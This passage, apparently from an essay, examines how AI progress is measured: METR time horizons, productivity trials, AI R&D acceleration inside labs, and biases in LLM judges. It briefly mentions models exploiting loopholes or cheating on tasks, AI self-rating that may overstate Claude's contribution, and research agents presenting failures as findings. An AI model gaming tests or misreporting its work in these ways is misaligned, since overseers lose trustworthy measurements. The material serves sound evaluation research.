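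But a reader who saw only that Fable's score had fallen from 66 to 53 might conclude that the model had got worse. As with replaced test items, the remedy is to run the old models on the new version too, and preferably to publish both sets of scores. Even then, models with the same score can differ greatly in cost. When both models scored 53, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63.

By November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead with 65 points. The index was on version 5 by then, so the 12-point difference between 53 and 65 doesn't measure how much Fable improved. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 was still ahead after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, but only at Fable's maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the leading models were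 tied at 62.

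## Measuring ability by the length of tasks completed

METR's time horizons give the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. This unit is easy to understand, whereas a reader can't tell what a model can do from its having 150 points on Epoch AI's index. The drawback is that somebody has to time people on the tasks, and the most informative tasks for today's best models take days.

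### From timing people to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and records how long they take. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

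Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR assumes that the chance of success depends on the task's length t as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

This is the item response curve again, with the logarithm of the human time as the item's difficulty and the logarithm of h as the model's ability. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A computer picks the h and β that best fit the model's results, giving each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate p as

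h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose version B solves 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. As task length rises by a factor of 16, its odds of success fall by the same factor, from 4 to 1/4, so β is 1. B's 50 per cent horizon is two hours, and its 80 per cent horizon is half an hour. With a β of 0.5, the same 50 per cent horizon would come with an 80 per cent horizon of 7.5 minutes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, the 80 per cent horizons were about a fifth as long as the 50 per cent ones.

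### What a two-hour horizon means

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's task-length estimates for well-known models: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. These times show progress more vividly than most index numbers do. Nguyen and Fithian think METR's chart helped to start the campaign to slow down AI development, whose supporters include the US senator Bernie Sanders.

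A model's time horizon is easy to misread. It measures task length by how long people take, and a model that succeeds is typically several times faster. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

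### New tasks, new horizons for old models

In January 2026 METR expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily exploit a loophole. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
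|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models were the same, and METR's switch to different testing software explains little of the change. The trend became steeper because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 21-fold at the first rate and about 48-fold at the second.

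METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new doubling time is within the old 95 per cent interval of 129 to 211 days, but this offers limited reassurance because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and most of these tasks were in both suites. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

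### How a better result can shorten the horizon

In one experiment, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

This happens because a logistic curve makes failure on a very easy task extremely unlikely, so even a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 99.9 per cent of one-minute tasks. A curve through those two points reaches 50 per cent at about 16 hours. If the model solved only 99 per cent of the one-minute tasks, the curve would reach 50 per cent at about 43 hours. METR's estimates are much less sensitive to such failures because it fits its curve to many tasks instead of two points.

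A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. METR's software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less.

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results, and the reasonable ones gave 50 per cent horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The growth rate seems less sensitive to the choice of curve. guyko81's *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* refitted the data for 18 models without assuming a logistic shape and still found that the horizon doubled about every four months.

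The 80 per cent horizon is less certain than the 50 per cent horizon, though it sounds more useful because few people want a tool that fails half the time. METR's alternative curves raise the 80 per cent figure by up to 100 per cent for recent models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that it is already about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon by more than the easy ones raise it. METR's note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026) adds that the curve has too few parameters to fit its two ends separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can have a shorter 80 per cent horizon as a result. I wouldn't use the 80 per cent figure to decide whether a model is reliable enough for a job.

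### How long a task really takes

METR had no valid human times for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The share is much higher among long tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured times for only five of them, down from six.

METR calculates that four out of five individual attempts take a time within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that four out of five expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed lengths, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to be in that group. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR can't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60 per cent.

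Failed attempts shift the estimates in the other direction. If somebody gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than the successful attempts indicate, but METR leaves that attempt out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

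The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the percentage growth from one model to the next stays the same. But a percentage error that grows with task length would distort that growth. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make long tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

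How long a task takes people, even if timed perfectly, may not match how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's curve did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but most of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was in the range where difficulty hardly rises.

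Measuring ability in hours therefore has the same problem as Epoch AI's index, where equal gains in points aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI solves this problem.

### Running out of long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 came out on 29 January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent interval from about five to 66 hours, and it depended heavily on a few tasks. Without the 15 per cent of the suite that is public, the estimate fell to seven hours and 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

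Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she considered that much too low. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because so few of the tasks are very long and many of the estimates of how long they take humans are guesses.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The interval around that estimate ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was either 11 hours or over 270, depending only on how cheating was treated.

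A model's horizon is also easier to inflate when it depends on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the range from one to four hours, where the leading models' horizons lay, contained 14 tasks. Public descriptions showed what kinds of task these might be, and many involved cybersecurity contests. A developer could have lengthened its model's horizon by training it for such contests.

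METR's next update came on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evidence on skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

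Longer tasks solve the shortage only if METR can find out how long they take people to complete. Timing four people on each of 30 month-long tasks would require about 19,000 hours of skilled work, or nearly $2 million at $100 an hour. A large AI company could easily pay for that, but the leading models might improve noticeably before the people finished. Estimating the times instead would make the measurements uncertain again.

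### Other tasks, other horizons

Other sets of tasks give very different time horizons. In April 2026, METR's main suite put the best model's horizon at about 12 hours, while early results from the MirrorCode benchmark showed agents completing coding tasks that would take people weeks. METR reports that one of these tasks was rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Copying an existing program is presumably a favourable case for AI, because the original shows exactly what the copy should do.

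Results on real research tasks suggest the opposite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. I made rough estimates for the last two rows of this table by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures, assuming that tasks in the two groups take a person 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
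|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. The last row is extrapolated a long way from tasks that the agents mostly failed, so it could easily be wrong. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google.

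Naam compares these with METR-style horizons of several hours and finds gaps of 33 and 41 times. The METR-style figures are extrapolated from scores on capability indexes, because METR hasn't measured the newest models. Some of the gap also comes from differences in how quickly the people used as the reference work. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume such experts, adjusting for a tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three or four times.

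The rest may come from differences in the kind of work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark, which seems too strong to me. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

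### How far apart two models must be

On the new suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon interval of 1.6 to 7.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5 has one of 170 to 729 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon is about 23 times longer if we compare the bottom of its interval with the top of GPT-4's, and over 450 times longer if we compare the opposite ends. Opus 4.5 is clearly more capable at this kind of work, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

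Successive versions are much harder to separate. If two models have intervals as wide as Opus 4.5's and their errors are independent, one horizon must be nearly three times the other for the difference to be statistically significant. At the post-2023 rate of progress, a gap that large takes more than six months to develop. B's lead over A, 82 per cent to 80, would correspond to a horizon only about 14 per cent longer if the tasks were all the same length and β were 1.

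METR calculates each model's interval separately, even though the models attempt the same tasks. Comparing two models task by task would be more sensitive and wouldn't require human times. Opus 4.5 failed at least one attempt on six public tasks, and Opus 4.6 did better on five of them and the same on the sixth. On one of the five, a machine-learning task, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. This selection favors Opus 4.6 because it excludes the tasks Opus 4.5 always solved, on which the newer model could only tie or do worse. But METR already has both models' results for the whole suite, so it could compare them on every task. The same method would work on month-long tasks that nobody has timed.

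## Whether better scores show up in real work, including AI research

People who switch to an AI model that completes longer tasks than their old one should get more done, but benchmarks can't show whether they do. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did a task well.

Testers can narrow this gap by using real work as the test. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 per cent. But the share of the marks a model earns may differ a lot from the share of the work it saves. Somebody who receives a report that is two-thirds right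 may need ten minutes to fix it, or may find it quicker to start again. To learn how much time AI saves, researchers have to compare people working with it and without it.

### With and without AI

The simplest comparison is to count finished work before and after a firm adopts a new version. Suppose programmers finish 100 jobs a month before their firm buys version B and 120 a month afterwards. B may have caused the increase, but the firm may also have started an easier project that month. If managers have announced a target for the number of jobs, programmers may also have started splitting large jobs in two.

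A better method subtracts the change among people who didn't start using AI. If their count rose from 100 to 110 over the same period, the estimated effect of B is 20 − 10 = 10 jobs. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. People usually start at different times, so researchers use a "staggered" version that lines up each person's record around the month they started. This removes lasting differences between people and trends that affect everyone, but not the effect of people's reasons for starting when they did. A programmer who tries an AI tool because a big project is beginning would probably have written more code that month anyway.

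A randomised trial deals with this by choosing at random who gets AI, or which tasks they may use it for. Such trials are hard to run because researchers have to find people who will work without AI when assigned to, and then wait for them to finish.

### A trial of early-2025 tools

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards estimated a cut of 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, a result that Dubach (2026) discusses in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

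That slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the models and the tools around them are much better. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant today, because companies still rely on their employees' estimates. These developers had just done the work, on code they knew, and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less. METR didn't trust either figure, because many developers now refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. In February 2026 METR announced that it would change the design.

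Trials also take so long that the model being tested has often been replaced before the results come out. METR published its first results in July 2025, after Anthropic had released the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A trial of B against A would be harder than a trial of AI against no AI, because the difference is smaller. Suppose people work 10 per cent faster with B than with A, and the times for comparable tasks typically vary by a factor of two in either direction. If we apply the power formula for benchmarks to the logarithm of working time, the trial needs about 830 tasks with each version. That makes about 1,660 in all, nearly seven times as many as in METR's trial, and both versions might be obsolete before the developers finished.

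### A company that asked for twice as much

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

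The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching twice the old level after roughly nine months of use. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were also larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

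He and colleagues were right to compare each developer with his or her own past. Early adopters were already more productive than their coworkers before adopting AI, by nearly two standard deviations, so simply comparing users with non-users would have counted that difference as an effect of AI. But the developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. With stricter controls for the calendar month, the gain at the observed level of use was 1.5 times. Those controls remove whatever changed for everyone at once, which may include part of the benefit of a better model.

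We therefore can't learn much from the study about whether a better model improves work. Anthropic released three models during the rollout, in September and November 2025 and in February 2026, and many programmers regarded the last two as big advances. He and colleagues couldn't separate the three models' effects, partly because the company's logs don't record which model a developer was using. A gain that takes nine months to develop is also hard to attribute to any one of three models released within five months.

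The setting favoured AI, because the company paid for unlimited use of the tools and encouraged experiments. He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even in this setting, the gain was mostly in newer code, with very little in old code.

The extra work also added to the load on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The proportion of changes that developers later had to reverse or fix stayed flat. That is reassuring about the faults people noticed, but the total number of reversals must have risen because there were so many more changes.

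The same thing seems to be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines. The decline also affected code with no sign of AI involvement, so AI's code needing less correction can't fully explain it.

### More code, few extra users

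Pull requests still measure activity, and a company can produce many more of them without improving what it sells. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, at each stage from writing code to releasing it. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

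| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI raised output by 1,630 per cent, 180 per cent or 30 per cent, depending on what one counts as output.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for human effort. If both matter equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), the output of a stage is

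(½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where x is the amount of code that arrives and h is the human effort available to review, test and release it. Both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. Even with unlimited code, output can double only if human effort rises by about 59 per cent. The limit would loosen if AI took over the later stages too, as automated reviewers had begun to do in He and colleagues' company.

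Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps released had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

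The design has its own biases. Demirer and colleagues matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. Anything else that changed during that year could look like an effect of AI, although they found no such effect when they applied the method to coding tools without AI. Counting releases also misses improvements within a release. The study covers mostly public code and excludes companies' internal software, which engineers at AI companies spend much of their time writing.

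### What it means for Claude to lead a quarter of the work

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. It published some of that evidence in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of its research and development Claude does.

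According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. It used its own models to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

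A share above a cut-off can jump, as this one did, when the average moves only a little. For example, if levels of automation are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, raising the average from 3.3 to 3.8 increases the share above 4 from 1 per cent to about 25 per cent. The ratings may also be biased, because Claude may overrate its own contribution or miss human work that nobody wrote down. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, but if engineers began to record more of what their agents did, the trend would be wrong too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of any standard method.

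In the same month, Anthropic reported that its progress showed no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible. Suppose research consists of a fixed amount of work done in sequence, and Claude does 26 per cent of it instantly. The other 74 per cent takes as long as before, so the whole process becomes 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, people would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast. Claude may help them do this, but they also have to check its work, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as well. Claude may also lead some work that nobody would otherwise have done, which would raise the index without replacing human effort.

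### Two years of progress in one

Seven weeks later METR reached a less reassuring conclusion, after its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR puts the true figure between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

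The central evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Earlier estimates differed partly because of which models METR could see. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its report on Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Adding unreleased Anthropic models raised the estimate to 1.9. Someone with access only to public models could still reasonably believe that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

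METR says the true acceleration may be smaller because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The estimate also depends on the index's assumption that a point is worth the same at every level.

It is harder still to say how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the reason, and attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it calls that number very uncertain. No randomised trial supports the estimate, and one would be hard to run, because a company can't develop half of its next model without AI and compare the halves. Outsiders also can't retrace METR's reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV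 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and the 2025 trial had already shown how badly developers can judge the effect of AI on their own productivity. Even if the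 answers were accurate, a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a colleague's review or an experiment to finish.

These uncertainties matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the policy and the assessment, the company seemed to have crossed it. If the threshold is a sustained doubling, an interval from 1.3 to 3 can't show whether it has been crossed. Earlier evidence under the same policy was weaker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion that the model couldn't easily replace junior researchers mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had agreed and were a random sample of a large staff, up to 17 per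 cent of their colleagues could still have disagreed.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

AI can speed up research without being able to do a whole project by itself. Conference reviewers' decisions are too inconsistent to show whether it can do one. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer could also submit dozens of AI-written papers and report only the one that was accepted.

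Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and web access, but it couldn't look up the answer because the paper was unpublished. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed what it wrote.

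The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the resulting failures as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

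The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although Kirgis and colleagues say that the papers were unambiguously poor. Two failures are also too few to rule out a success rate as high as 78 per cent, by the formula for repeated failures. The detailed reviews and logs are more informative than the count, and GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's own harness on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

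These results fit METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. An agent that can do all the engineering but can't recognise a dead end could save a good researcher a lot of time.

### When faster research would feed itself

If AI doubles the speed of a company's research, the research might stay at that pace, or each better model might speed up work on the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out what one would have to measure to tell these cases apart. They call the second case self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power for training stay fixed.

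Their model follows an improvement around a loop. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same computing power. That model adds to the company's research effort, and more effort finds further improvements in the algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

(g_A/g_R) × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1,

where

- g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which rises as companies need less computing power to train a model to a given level;
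- g_R is the growth rate of research effort, counting people, experiments and AI agents;
- ε_RC is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 per cent rise in capability;
- ε_CA is the percentage rise in capability from a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency.

If the product is 0.6, a 10 per cent improvement leads to another 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent, and so on, adding up to about 25 per cent in total. If the product is above 1, each improvement is bigger than the last. The ratio g_A/g_R accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because it falls when research effort has to grow quickly to keep progress steady.

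Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, about 60 per cent of that threshold. If the index rises by 14 points a year, a 9 per cent gain per point would more than triple research productivity annually, so even a very large benefit from AI needn't be self-sustaining.

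That framing is useful, but the inputs are too uncertain to give an answer. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows across the whole training process range from 3.5 to ten times a year. Compared as growth rates, using logarithms, those differ by a factor of 1.8, more than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent. The 9 per cent comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports are fragile. In Anthropic's Slack polls, the average answer of 12 times was double what employees had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model was less than five points better on the index, that doubling alone would imply more than 15 per cent a point, but a Slack poll is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion.

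In a note for METR, two of the nine economists on the paper say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress. The other links would be easier to measure if companies published more. OpenAI has begun to do so. Its paper *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare how well their models predict text they weren't trained on. On OpenAI's main dataset, the average error, on a logarithmic scale, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. This measure doesn't require experts to write questions, and it has worked for every generation of OpenAI's models. But it covers only the first stage of training, and OpenAI concedes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of error.

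The economists' model also allows for progress that stays narrow. An AI system may become excellent at improving training algorithms, where a program can score the result, without improving as fast at law or management. The loop and any index made up of similar tasks would then accelerate, while most people's work changed much more slowly. Detecting this would require measuring the abilities that help AI research separately from those that other employers pay for.

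Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much computing power they use to train each model and how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI agents.

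## Whether an AI judge can grade a system as good as itself

When Anthropic estimated how much of its research Claude leads, it used its own models to rate the work. Testers often use a language model as a judge when no program can check the answers and expert graders would be too slow or expensive. But they usually most want to test the newest model, which may be better than any judge they have.

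### Grades, choices and rubrics

A tester can ask a judge to give an answer an absolute grade, such as 4 out of 5, or to pick the better of two answers. Either request can include a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain or avoid.

Absolute grades are useful for tracking a system over time, but only if the scale stays the same. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, notes that three popular tools grade whether an answer is faithful to its source text, but one uses a scale of 1 to 5, another gives 0 or 1, and the third gives yes or no. Even with a single tool, a score may rise from 90 to 92 per cent in a month only because somebody fixed a typo in the judge's prompt and made the judge more lenient. The remedy, as with a revised benchmark, is to regrade the old version of the system with the changed judge.

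Pairwise choices avoid a drifting scale and worked best for comparing transcripts of saturated tasks, but they don't show whether either answer is good.

### Position, length and self-preference

A judge has position bias if its choice depends on which answer it reads first, and length bias if it favours longer answers regardless of quality. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models for these and other biases, including a tendency to favour answers that cite authorities.

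| | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice after swapping the answers | 87.4% | 80.0% | 83.7% |
| Right answer chosen in the length test | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Right answer chosen when the wrong one has invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

The last two rows reflect the judge's ability as well as its bias, because a judge that can't tell which answer is right will also do badly. Asking the judge to look for bias in its first verdict and then decide again improved 20 of the 21 results in the study. Showing each pair in both orders is a simpler remedy for position bias.

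Length bias seems to be declining in the best models. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found it in several cheap judges but not in frontier ones. One of the cheap judges, GPT-4o-mini, always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content, though it marked down obvious filler.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, matters most when a judge grades a model like itself. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10 per cent higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25 per cent higher win rate, but both models are long obsolete. In a related test, Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review verdicts labelled as either its own or another model's. The label changed its accuracy by at most 0.8 points, but a judge could be fair about its past verdicts and still favour its own answers.

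Comparing two systems cancels any bias that the judge shows equally to both. If the judge is one of the two, as when a company uses its own model to compare that model with a rival's, any preference it has for its own output remains in the result.

### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

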